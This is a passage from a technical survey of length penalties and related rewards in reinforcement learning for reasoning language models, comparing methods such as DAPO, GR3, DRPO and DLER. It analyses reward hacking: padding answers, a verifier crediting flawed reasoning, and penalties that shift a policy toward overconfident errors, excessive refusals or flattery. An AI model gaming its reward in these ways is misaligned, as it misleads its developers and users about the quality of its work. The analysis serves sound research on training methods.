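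Some of these results have held up less well than others on newer models. When Zhao and colleagues tested ODIN on Qwen2.5-7B, it shortened best-of-8 answers from 148 tokens to 115. But with DPO, length fell only from 254 tokens to 244, and the length-controlled win rate rose by less than half a point. They were testing ODIN as a competitor to their own method and may not have found its best settings. The PPO experiments of Singhal and colleagues and of Shen and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, with reward models that favored long answers. Fein and colleagues tested both calibration and the probe on the recent Skywork and AllenAI reward models, several of which penalize wordiness, but they used the corrected scores to choose among sampled answers, not to train a policy.

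## Penalising length in the reward

Verifiers have no length bias, but the models trained with them often write longer answers than developers want to pay for. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 used about 1,000 tokens to add 2 and 3, while other models used about ten. The usual remedy is a length penalty, a term in the reward that falls as an answer gets longer or passes a limit. Singhal and colleagues tried an early length penalty with learned rewards, and it often kept the reward from rising at all. With a verifier, developers can measure accuracy and length separately, so they can see how much accuracy they lose by adding a penalty.

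### A ramp near the token cap

The developers of *DAPO* considered it a source of noise that truncated answers count as wrong, even those with sound reasoning. They first tried masking, which leaves truncated answers out of the loss. They then added a penalty that starts before the cap and grows steadily:

- 0, if ℓ ≤ L − B
- (L − B − ℓ)/B, if L − B < ℓ ≤ L
- −1, if ℓ > L

Here ℓ is the answer's length, L the cap and B the width of the ramp. DAPO used a cap of 20,480 tokens and a ramp of 4,096, so the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches 0.5 at 18,432 and 1 at the cap. Its verifier gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer at the cap therefore scores 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. The penalty also applies to wrong answers, so they can score as low as −2.

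Whether a long correct answer outscores a short wrong one depends on the scale of the reward. If the verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, subtracting the full penalty gives a correct answer at the length cap the same score as a short wrong one. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) halves the penalty for this reason. It also starts increasing the penalty at each task's own budget, so the same rule works for tasks with different limits.

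In DAPO's experiments with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, masking raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. Adding a looser clipping limit raised it to 38%, and adding the ramp raised it to 41%. The ramp was tested only in combination with the other two changes, so its three-point gain doesn't show its effect alone. *VL Norm* (2025) found no benefit from masking or the ramp when training a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a number puzzle. Masking gave the longest answers, probably because running past the cap was no longer penalised. The ramp gave the shortest, which probably limited exploration and accuracy, according to the paper.

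A ramp only penalises answers close to the cap, so it is a mild control unless the developer starts it early or makes it steep. *ReSPO* starts it at 4,096 tokens under a cap of 8,192, so it covers half the permitted range. *DARTS* (2026) kept DAPO's settings after finding that a larger penalty lowered downstream task performance by 2% to 7%. To shorten training further, it samples more answers than it needs and trains mostly on the shortest, along with the longest one. This doesn't change the rewards, so a long correct answer can still get a large positive advantage.

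### Comparing answers within a group

A fixed limit ignores how much reasoning a problem needs. The technical report on Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, instead compares each answer with the others in its group. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, give the formula as

S = 0.5 − (ℓ − ℓ_min)/(ℓ_max − ℓ_min) for a correct answer, and min(S, 0) for a wrong one

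where ℓ_min and ℓ_max are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. Training adds S, times a weight, to the verifier's reward. The shortest answer gains half the weight if it is correct, and the longest loses half the weight either way. A wrong answer gains nothing from being short, but it loses reward if its length is above the middle of the range.

That last rule can do harm on problems the model never solves. Suppose four wrong answers have 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 and 6,000 tokens. Their length terms are 0, 0, −0.25 and −0.5, and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are about 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. The penalty's weight cancels in that division, so even a tiny penalty produces a full-sized update toward shorter answers. When Li, Lou and colleagues tried the formula in their own setup, training collapsed, which they attribute to adding a length term that does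 not depend on success.

Arora and Zanette avoid this by penalising only correct answers. They subtract a multiple of σ((ℓ − mean length)/s), where σ is the logistic function and s is the standard deviation of the group's lengths. But on easy problems, a model's answers are often nearly the same length. If s is 20 tokens, an answer 20 tokens longer than the mean loses as much reward as one 2,000 tokens longer than the mean would on a problem where s is 2,000. Kimi's formula has the same weakness because it divides by the range of lengths.

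Li, Lou and colleagues give an example of this effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Arora and Zanette's rule. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the model wrote one garbled line of trigonometry and answered −2i instead of the correct −2 + 7i.

### A target length in the prompt

L1, a method by Aggarwal and Welleck, states the desired length in the prompt and rewards the model for keeping to it:

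reward = correctness − λ · |ℓ − target|

The user can then choose a length for each request. The exact form of the method penalises answers that are shorter than the target as well as those that are longer. With a target of 2,000 tokens and λ = 0.0002, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens scores 0.8, and padding it to 2,000 would raise its score to 1. A variant called L1-Max treats the target as an upper limit. Both versions require someone to decide how many tokens a problem needs before it has been solved.

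Li, Chen and colleagues found that the released L1-Max model lost more accuracy by giving short answers than their own method did. L1-Max had a different starting point from the other models they compared, so the result is weak evidence about the reward formula.

### When a correct answer counts as a mistake

All these penalties can lead GRPO to discourage correct answers. Suppose a model answers a problem four times. Three answers are correct, with lengths of 1,000, 1,500 and 4,000 tokens, and the fourth is wrong. The reward for a correct answer is 1, minus 0.2 for each thousand tokens after the first thousand, and the reward for a wrong answer is 0. The rewards are then 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0, with a mean of 0.575. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the longest correct answer has an advantage of 0.4 − 0.575 = −0.175, so the update lowers the probability of every token in it. Without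 the penalty, its advantage would have been +0.25.

Li, Chen and colleagues consider this the root cause of the accuracy that length penalties cost. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, derive the advantage for a penalty of γ per token on correct answers. If a share ρ of the group is correct and the correct answers average L̄ tokens, a correct answer of length ℓ has the advantage

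A = (1 − ρ) − γ(ℓ − ρL̄)

A fair comparison would set ℓ against L̄, the average of the other correct solutions. But wrong answers have no length term, which pulls the benchmark down to ρL̄, an effect that Peng and colleagues call dilution of the length baseline. For any penalty p on correct answers, with average p̄ among them, the formula can be rearranged as

A = (1 − ρ)(1 − p̄) − (p − p̄)

The first part is the credit for being correct, and the second compares the answer's penalty with those of the other correct answers. In the example, p is 0.6 and p̄ is 0.233, so the two parts are 0.192 and 0.367. Dilution reduces the credit from 0.25 to 0.192. Without dilution, the advantage would still be negative, at −0.117, because the answer is so much longer than the other two.

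The sign of the advantage therefore depends heavily on how often the model succeeds. If only the 4,000-token answer were correct, its advantage would be +0.3, and dividing by the standard deviation would give 1.73, the same as with no penalty. If all four answers were correct, correctness would add nothing to their advantages, and every answer with an above-average penalty would have a negative advantage.

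Li, Lou and colleagues prove that no choice of penalty strength avoids this when nearly every answer in a group is correct. When every answer is correct, the strength of a subtracted penalty cancels out of GRPO's advantages. DAPO discards groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. *Residual Advantage* keeps them, so its length penalty can produce an update on problems the model has already mastered.

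A negative advantage for a long correct answer is not always harmful. If the model can reliably solve the problem in 1,000 tokens, the penalty is meant to move probability away from a 4,000-token solution. But the same network may also learn to avoid checking and backtracking on problems that need them.

### Multiplying the reward

Li, Lou and colleagues propose GR3, short for group relative reward rescaling, which multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it:

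reward = R / (1 + αℓ/ℓ̄)

Here R is the original reward and ℓ̄ is the average length of all answers in the group, right or wrong. With α = 0.33, the paper's setting for mathematics, a correct answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length. Dividing by the average length avoids the extreme sensitivity of Arora and Zanette's rule, because the average does not approach zero when the answers become similar in length.

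The paper shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, multiplying the reward by a length factor is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from correct answers only. The difference between multiplying and subtracting matters for learned rewards, which vary continuously. If a developer subtracts λℓ, where ℓ is response length and λ is the penalty weight, the policy can gain reward by shortening a poor answer as easily as a good one. In the experiments, subtracting the penalty led to rapid shortening and worse task performance at every weight tested.

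The researchers chose α so that an answer with the group's highest original reward and average length would not have a negative advantage. They measured how often this held early in training and took the largest α for which it held at least 99.9% of the time. Raising α to 1 shortened answers more but lost much of the gain in accuracy.

They also trained Qwen3-8B on everyday conversations with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. On the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark, GRPO raised the score from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GR3 reached 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. Fein and colleagues had found that reward models in this series penalise heavily padded mathematical solutions, but GRPO training with one of them still made conversational answers much longer.

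For conversation, α was 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than for mathematics. It reduces the reward of an average-length answer by only about 0.1%. Such a small penalty probably works because answers in a group often have very similar scores, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges small differences.

### Separating length from correctness

DRPO, short for decoupled reward policy optimization, replaces GRPO's advantages entirely. It raises the average log-probability per token of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones, with a limit on how far each update can move the policy. Length affects only the relative weights of the correct answers:

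weight = exp(r/λ) / (average of exp(r/λ) over correct answers), with r = 1 − ℓ/C

where C is the maximum length. A weight is never negative, so the update never pushes directly against a correct answer. With C = 8,000 and λ = 0.5, the correct answers of 1,000, 1,500 and 4,000 tokens have weights of 1.27, 1.12 and 0.60. With λ = 0.1, the strongest setting that Li, Chen and colleagues tried, the weights are 1.92, 1.03 and 0.05. The longest answer avoids a penalty but contributes almost nothing. Averaging log-probabilities per token also gives DRPO the per-response weighting that already favours short correct answers.

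Dynamic decoupled conditional advantage (DDCA), the method of Peng and colleagues, keeps ordinary advantages but computes one for correctness and one for length:

A = A_correct − β · A_length

To compute the second term, DDCA measures how many standard deviations each correct answer's length is above or below the average for correct answers. A logistic function converts this to a number between 0 and 1. DDCA then subtracts the other correct answers' average from each answer's number and multiplies the result by the share of answers in the group that are correct. Wrong answers have no length advantage.

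The table shows the advantages these rules produce for the group of four, before any division by the standard deviation. DDCA's advantages are rescaled to the same baseline as the others.

| Rule | 1,000 tokens, correct | 1,500 tokens, correct | 4,000 tokens, correct | 3,000 tokens, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Subtracted penalty | +0.43 | +0.33 | −0.18 | −0.58 |
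| GR3, α = 0.33 | +0.29 | +0.24 | +0.06 | −0.59 |
| DDCA, β = 0.2 | +0.28 | +0.27 | +0.20 | −0.75 |

GR3 gives the long correct answer an advantage only just above zero, and with α = 1 that advantage would be about −0.05. DDCA gives it an advantage further above zero, mostly because DDCA's length term is bounded and has a small weight. DDCA also keeps the full penalty for the wrong answer, while GR3 and the subtracted length penalty weaken it by lowering the group's mean reward. If all four answers were correct, though, DDCA would also give the longest one a negative advantage.

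Li, Chen and colleagues tested DRPO on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, comparing each method with the same method without a length reward. On average across four sets of mathematics problems, DRPO shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's answers from 3,053 tokens to 1,502 and reduced its accuracy by 2.6%. Arora and Zanette's method shortened answers from 2,975 tokens to 1,841 and reduced accuracy by 7.1%. The evaluation stopped every answer at 8,000 tokens, which favours models with short answers, so the loss in accuracy might be larger under a higher limit.

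### Adjusting the penalty to difficulty

Multiplying the length term by the share of correct answers weakens the penalty on problems the model rarely solves. Peng and colleagues tested this weighting on a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, separately from the comparison among correct answers.

| Version | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.0%, 4,662 tokens | 21.9%, 12,158 tokens |
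| Full DDCA | 86.2%, 3,248 tokens | 26.5%, 9,616 tokens |
| No adjustment for difficulty | 86.3%, 3,044 tokens | 21.9%, 8,992 tokens |
| Length compared across the whole group | 86.5%, 3,973 tokens | 25.4%, 11,111 tokens |

Without the adjustment for difficulty, the gain on AIME disappeared. Comparing lengths across the whole group reduced accuracy only slightly but left answers longer. This does not fit the paper's theory very well, since dilution should have made the penalty on correct answers too harsh. The AIME figures are also noisy. In a separate sweep over β, no setting scored above 24.9%, although the full method reached 26.5% in the main comparison.

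ALP, which Li, Chen and colleagues used as a baseline, also multiplies the penalty by the solve rate, so it penalises length more on easier questions. Its most efficient 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.9% with 2,170 tokens, while DRPO's scored 71.4% with 1,502. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) proposes penalising the length of correct answers to easy questions, and using either no penalty or DAPO's ramp on hard ones. For questions in between, the penalty can apply to incorrect answers instead.

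### Whether hard problems suffer more

The effect of penalising length depends on the penalty. In the table, each arrow runs from the result of reinforcement learning without a length penalty to the result with one. All the models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The "linear penalty" deducts a fixed amount per token from the reward for correct answers. Peng and colleagues tested it with GRPO, but their comparison run without a penalty used RLOO, a similar algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

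| Method and model size | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty, 1.5B | GSM8K: 85.1% → 76.1%, 1,921 → 421 tokens | AIME 2025: 25.0% → 23.3%, 11,202 → 10,160 tokens |
| DDCA, 1.5B | GSM8K: 85.1% → 85.0%, 1,921 → 1,211 tokens | AIME 2025: 25.0% → 26.5%, 11,202 → 9,616 tokens |
| Arora and Zanette's rule, 1.5B | MATH-500: 87.2% → 60.5%, 5,788 → 1,265 tokens | AIME 2024: 41.0% → 41.3%, 12,885 → 10,412 tokens |
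| No reward past 4,000 tokens, 1.5B | MATH-500: 87.2% → 86.5%, 5,788 → 1,438 tokens | AIME 2024: 41.0% → 32.5%, 12,885 → 3,419 tokens |
| GR3, 1.5B | MATH-500: 87.2% → 88.7%, 5,788 → 2,405 tokens | AIME 2024: 41.0% → 44.0%, 12,885 → 8,760 tokens |
| GR3, 7B | MATH-500: 92.1% → 94.0%, 5,006 → 1,764 tokens | AIME 2024: 57.1% → 60.1%, 11,079 → 7,923 tokens |

A fixed limit of 4,000 tokens hardly changed the score on MATH-500 but lowered it by more than eight points on AIME, where answers had averaged nearly 13,000 tokens. The linear penalty and Arora and Zanette's rule lowered scores most on MATH-500, the easier benchmark. One would expect this if length determines the advantages whenever nearly every answer is correct, because the model would then learn to shorten its reasoning on easy problems until it started making mistakes.

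DRPO shortened a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers on GSM8K from 1,563 tokens to 356, with a 1.1% loss in performance. The loss was larger on harder benchmarks. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest weakening the length reward for hard questions, which DRPO does not yet do.

The gains from GR3 are harder to explain than the losses, since a penalty adds no information about which answers are correct. Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that shorter answers concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, however, the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with GR3 (41.6%) than with GRPO (42.4%), though it used 7,504 tokens instead of 10,956. DDCA's gain on AIME also did not carry over to DeepScaleR, a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 31.1% before DDCA training to 29.8% after,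 while its answers shrank from 8,301 tokens to 6,109.

### Wrong answers without a penalty

A penalty on correct answers alone leaves the length of wrong answers uncontrolled. *Residual Advantage* uses the reward

R = correct × clip((12,000 − ℓ)/4,000, 0, 1)

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A correct answer gets full reward up to 8,000 tokens and none at the cap of 12,000. In the run described earlier, correct answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while incorrect ones grew to between 9,000 and 12,000.

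The penalty probably doesn't explain why correct answers stayed short. Their average length was less than half the length at which the penalty starts, so most of them probably never incurred it. The reward also doesn't explain why wrong answers grew longer, because every wrong answer scores zero whatever its length.

Wrong answers can use most of the tokens even when most answers are correct. If 60% of answers were correct and averaged 4,000 tokens, and the rest averaged 10,500, the wrong answers would use 64% of all tokens. Penalising the length of wrong answers would reduce this, but on problems the model cannot yet solve, it would also reward giving up early. A tight cap on response length limits token use without rewarding one wrong answer over another for being shorter.

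### Simply cutting answers off

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that the choice of penalty matters less than the training algorithm. Their method, from NVIDIA, cuts off training answers at 4,000 tokens and gives unfinished answers no reward. Earlier attempts at this lowered accuracy, and the researchers identify three causes.

At the start of training, all 16 answers to nearly half the prompts received zero reward, mostly because they exceeded the length limit. Later, close to 40% of prompts had 16 correct answers, which were typically short. Discarding both kinds of group helps the policy make use of the allowed length. Answers shortened quickly and then grew back toward the limit when these groups were discarded, but settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit, when they were kept.

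The cutoff also makes rewards noisier, which distorts GRPO's division by each group's standard deviation. DLER still subtracts the group mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. (Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by a standard deviation.) On AIME 2024, accuracy kept falling under GRPO, but with batch-wide scaling it began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around three points higher at a similar length.

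Finally, DLER raises the upper clipping limit. Clipping had blocked only about 1% of tokens, but many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | After DLER |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.8%, 16,916 tokens | 34.4%, 3,551 tokens |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 55.4%, 13,241 tokens | 55.6%, 3,230 tokens |
| 7B, MATH | 93.6%, 3,999 tokens | 94.2%, 1,634 tokens |
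| 7B, Olympiad Bench | 58.2%, 8,837 tokens | 60.5%, 2,592 tokens |

Wrong answers shortened more than correct ones. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's average number of reasoning steps fell from 736 to 131 for wrong answers and from 245 to 108 for correct ones. A version with a 2,000-token limit for problems the model solves at least half the time saved about another 10% of tokens, but accuracy on AIME fell to 53.9%.

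These results compare DLER with the models before reinforcement learning, which is an easy standard because training without a length penalty usually raises accuracy. Li, Lou and colleagues evaluated the released DLER models alongside their own GRPO runs. On AIME 2024, DLER's 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 34.3%, above the starting model's 30.0% but below the 39.6% from GRPO without a penalty. It scored less than two points higher than the model they trained with a plain cutoff at 4,000 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter DLER model scored 49.5%, below its starting point of 52.4% and about six points below the figure reported in *DLER*. The gap between the two reported scores is hard to attribute to random sampling, even on a test with only 30 problems.

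When Liu, Dong and colleagues combined their algorithm, DLER, with L1-Max and other penalties, the results lay along a single curve of accuracy against length. Each penalty changed the balance between the two, but none improved both. This seems to conflict with the case for GR3 and DRPO. Both findings may hold if the form of the penalty matters most in groups where every answer is correct, because DLER discards those groups.

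A cutoff also needs the least compute of these controls, because generation stops at the limit. Methods such as L1-Max can penalise a long answer only after the model has finished it. Short answers also leave time for more attempts. The 7-billion-parameter DLER model took 85 seconds to write 256 answers to an AIME problem, and at least one was correct for 83% of the problems. To match that rate, the original model needed 16 answers per problem, which took 221 seconds. The extra attempts are useful only if someone can tell which answer is correct.

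### What developers have published

The published recipes differ widely. Moonshot AI described a within-group penalty for Kimi k1.5, and ByteDance's Seed team, working with Tsinghua University, released DAPO's ramp with its training code. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward covered correctness and layout, and only a token cap limited response length. *DAPO* says that OpenAI's account of o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 both conceal key training details, so these examples are a poor guide to what the largest developers use. Researchers were still using DAPO's ramp in 2026, in both *DARTS* and *ReSPO*.

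NVIDIA's test of DLER on its own reasoning model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, better reflects the problem a developer faces with a finished product. With a limit of 6,000 tokens, average length fell from 5,996 tokens to 2,735. Accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 66.4% to 63.5%, while three of the other four benchmarks improved slightly. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the loss to public training problems that were too easy for such a strong model. They recovered the lost accuracy without further training by keeping only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaling them by 0.7 and adding them to the original model. The merged model scored 66.7% on AIME, and its answers averaged 3,237 tokens.

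## When a change in length is reward exploitation

A policy exploits its reward when its score rises but its answers get no better, whether or not their length changes. Developers tend to look for exploitation in the length curve because it is easy to plot, but at least three different processes can produce the same curve.

If answers grow longer during training, the reward may favor padding, in which case the developer has to repair the reward. The loss formula may instead be lengthening answers without raising their reward, and then repairing the reward will not help. Or the longer answers may be better, in which case suppressing the growth makes the model worse. The same three possibilities exist when answers shrink. For example, the policy trained on a frozen critic exploited its reward by writing less.

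### A test for each case

| Case | Reward | Quality | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Rises because length changed | Level or lower | Pad or trim answers without changing their content, then score them again |
| Optimisation artefact | Gains nothing from the change in length | Usually level | Repeat the run with the same reward and different token weights in the loss |
| Learning | Rises | Rises | Repeat the run with length held near its starting value, and see whether quality rises as much |

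To tell whether a change in length is reward exploitation, a developer has to judge quality by a measure that played no part in training, such as accuracy on unseen problems with known answers. If the developer judges quality by the training reward, exploitation and learning look the same because both raise it.

The rubric-trained policy whose answers nearly tripled in length is close to a clear case of exploitation. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, judges working without the rubric rated the trained policy above its starting point only on completeness, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They rated it lower on factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality. A panel of stronger judges also rejected a growing share of the criteria that the training grader newly credited, from 39% early on to 65% later. The quality ratings come from a single training run.

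Rewarding length does not always lead to reward exploitation. Policies trained on a reward for length alone still won more comparisons than the original model, so their answers may have improved even though the reward did not measure quality.

Whether longer answers are better can also depend on how people use them. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained policies with several methods of length control and found that accuracy in mathematics and programming peaked at an intermediate length. But the accuracy of the most common answer across samples kept improving with length, even where single-sample accuracy had levelled off or declined. The individual answers must therefore have become more scattered around the most common one. A user who samples once would want the shorter policy, while one who takes a majority vote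 might want the longer one.

### Whether growth caused by the loss counts

Fatemi and colleagues argue that growth in length caused by the loss is "fundamentally different from reward hacking", by which they mean using an unintended shortcut to raise the return without solving the task. In their PPO run on four unsolvable problems, every answer earned −0.5, so no shortcut could have raised the return, yet answers still grew longer. *From Prolixity to Precision*, from the researchers' company, Wand AI, explains more plainly that a longer answer dilutes the penalty.

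Fatemi and colleagues are right under the definition used here, since the reward did not rise. However, their argument is weak where they say that the sole objective of reinforcement learning is to minimise the loss, which they equate with maximising expected return. In their own experiment, the loss fell while the return stayed at −0.5, so the two are not equivalent. The loss is only a means of finding changes that raise the reward, and dividing by length makes it less accurate. Someone who regards the loss as the real objective could fairly say that the policy gamed it. That disagreement is about terminology, and the remedy in either case is to change the loss.

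Their theorem also assumes that R = r − V, the final reward minus the value model's last prediction, has the same sign as r. The push on length comes from R, but the value model is trained to predict the reward. Once it predicts −0.5 for answers that always earn −0.5, R is zero and the push disappears. If it overshoots to −0.6, R is +0.1 and the push reverses. The theorem therefore applies while the value model still overestimates the reward, and cannot by itself explain growth that continues after the reward has become predictable.

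The company's account includes a result that fits the theory better. It describes training on four sets of competition problems that the model initially solved 37.5%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25% of the time. Answers shortened faster on the easier sets and grew longer on the hardest. If the model writes eight answers per problem, as in the paper's experiments, all eight will be wrong about 60% of the time at a 6.25% success rate, compared with about 2% of the time at 37.5%. The hardest set therefore came close to the all-failure condition, in which the loss favours longer answers.

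Growth in response length that begins as an artefact can lead to learning. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that a model pushed to write more will sometimes reach a correct answer simply by continuing, and that training then reinforces the success. A single run cannot confirm that the extra length came before the gain in accuracy, because both rise together. A second run without dividing the loss by response length, as in the comparison of GRPO with Dr. GRPO, would be more informative.

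### Whether a correctness reward leaves a route through length

Han and colleagues also conclude that policies do not hack a right-or-wrong reward through length, but for a different reason. In their formula for GRPO, the net push is toward longer answers only when correct answers are longer than incorrect ones. Padding alone does not increase the reward, so they see "no length channel to exploit".

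If the reward measures quality perfectly, a change in length that raises the reward is almost by definition not exploitation, because there is no gap between reward and quality to exploit. The argument therefore depends on the verifier, and most verifiers check only the final answer. Han and colleagues give an example of flawed reasoning that passed their verifier. The problem asks how many three-digit numbers have an odd number of even digits, and the correct answer is 450. The model counted five possible even digits for the first position, although a three-digit number can't start with zero, and then made a second counting error that cancelled the first. It checked its work by another method, got 400, and still answered 450.

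The failed check made this answer longer and exposed a contradiction, but the answer earned the same reward as a sound solution. The policy can gain reward by writing longer answers if the extra length gives it more chances to reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Han and colleagues used another model to read the reasoning, and it agreed with the verifier on 85% to 90% of answers during training. In many of the disagreements, the verifier accepted an answer that the other model rejected, though some of those rejections were probably mistakes.

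The derivation also gives every token equal weight, as in Han and colleagues' runs. With GRPO's original division by length, the loss can change response length even when correct and incorrect answers have the same average length. That change would be an artefact rather than exploitation, so it does not refute their claim about hacking. It does limit their claim that GRPO only amplifies the link between length and correctness in its samples. Neither their argument nor that of Fatemi and colleagues applies to a learned reward that favours long or short answers.

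### Credit for the correct part of a wrong answer

Han and colleagues' own method, Cliff, shows how a seemingly sensible refinement of a correctness reward can create a route through length. A teacher model solves the problem first. If the verifier confirms its solution, the teacher reads each of the policy's answers and marks the first mistake in the wrong ones. Where GRPO would give correct answers the advantage A₁ and wrong ones A₀, Cliff gives each token

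- A₁ − b in a correct answer
- λA₁ − b in a wrong answer, before the first mistake
- A₀ − b in a wrong answer, from the first mistake on

Here λ is the share of credit that goes to the correct opening of a wrong answer, and b is an offset that makes the advantages average zero over all tokens in the group.

Han and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with three values of λ and compared the results on four sets of mathematics problems.

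| Training | Mean length | Average accuracy | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1,279 tokens | 61.68% | 32.01% |
| Cliff, no credit (λ = 0) | 1,506 tokens | 65.66% | 36.98% |
| Cliff, half credit (λ = 0.5) | 1,481 tokens | 64.67% | 35.80% |
| Cliff, full credit (λ = 1) | 1,959 tokens | 63.98% | 33.66% |

Going from no credit to full credit added 453 tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. To see why, suppose half the answers in a group are correct, every answer has 1,000 tokens, and the first mistake in each wrong answer comes after 500 tokens. Then A₁ is +1, A₀ is −1, and the token advantages are as follows.

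| Credit | Correct answers | Opening of wrong answers | After the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| Half | +0.625 | +0.125 | −1.375 |
| Full | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 |

With full credit, the opening of a wrong answer gets as much reinforcement per token as a correct answer. A 500-token opening receives 250 in total, and if the policy stretches it to 900 tokens before making the same mistake, it receives 450 at the same offset. This reinforces putting off the difficult step more than attempting it. Without credit, the opening has a negative advantage, so stretching it gains nothing.

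A wrong answer can even receive more reward than a correct one. Correct answers averaged about 0.3 of the 4,096-token cap, so with full credit, a wrong answer that avoids mistakes until just before the cap would receive more than three times the total reward of an average correct answer. Han and colleagues calculate that λ below about 0.3 prevents this. They chose zero because ensuring that a longer opening never increases an answer's reward requires a much smaller λ.

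Lengthening the opening of an answer is exploitation only if the extra text is useless. Han and colleagues point out that Cliff is meant to reward extra text that makes real progress on the problem. The teacher has to tell the two apart, but it is instructed never to mark a step as a mistake for being merely unnecessary or verbose, only for faults such as repetition and gibberish, so padding can go unmarked. Answers that run past the length cap posed a similar problem, because the teacher might find nothing wrong in unfinished reasoning. Han and colleagues therefore treat those answers as wrong from the first token.

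They attribute the growth under full credit to this incentive to pad, but they do not report checking the longer answers for padding. Another possible cause is the offset b, which lowers the advantage of every end token and, in the example, doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 when λ goes from 0 to 1. The lower advantage makes stopping less likely whether or not the policy has learned to pad, so part of the growth may be an artefact. Either cause should also have produced some growth under half credit, yet length hardly changed. Because there is one result for each setting, the experiment supports the warning about full credit better than it supports any particular threshold.

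### When a length penalty moves the bias elsewhere

A developer who finds that a policy is padding its answers can penalise length, but the policy may then exploit another bias in the reward model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. It can happen because superficial features of text are correlated. For example, reward models tend to score confident answers higher than hedged ones, and hedging also adds words, so a length penalty strengthens the incentive to leave hedges out.

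Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with GRPO. The reward was the Skywork-Llama-8B score minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens, and they ran each setting with four random seeds. They then tested the policies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on TriviaQA, where the model answers general-knowledge questions in its own words and states how confident it is. The last row gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

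| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 192 tokens | 204 tokens | 188 tokens | 170 tokens |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

With the strongest penalty, answers were a sixth shorter than without one, but the policy was more confident and wrong more often. Training without a penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both changes. Someone who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success.

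The size of the damage is uncertain. The four seeds differed widely, so the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%. Most of the changes under the weaker penalty could be due to chance. The training cap of 256 tokens also left little room for responses to grow, so the results may not apply to policies that write long answers.

The explanation is less certain than the result. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and a preference for confident wording does not obviously make a model forget facts. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the penalised policy's more confident answers earned more reward than its less confident ones. They take the steady MMLU score as evidence against general damage, but an MMLU answer is a single letter, so the score would not reflect damage to written answers.

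A length penalty can shift the bias to different behaviours. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which policies trained with PPO and a length penalty still got worse late in training, apparently by refusing requests out of excessive caution. The bias might also shift to flattery. In 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement, but in the Llama runs the policy did not become significantly more or less likely to give in when a user objected.

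### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of prompts and answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can, in general, show whether the correction removed a bias or moved it, even if the tester knows the real quality of every answer in the set. This is because training produces new answers, and the effect of the correction depends on how length, quality and other features vary together in those answers.

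A simplified version of the proof uses a reward equal to length plus confidence plus quality, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The correction removes length from the reward. The three features are unrelated in the test set, but length may correlate with the other two in the starting policy's answers. With a KL penalty of strength 1, removing length lowers the average of each other feature by its correlation with length, or raises it if the correlation is negative.

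| Starting policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
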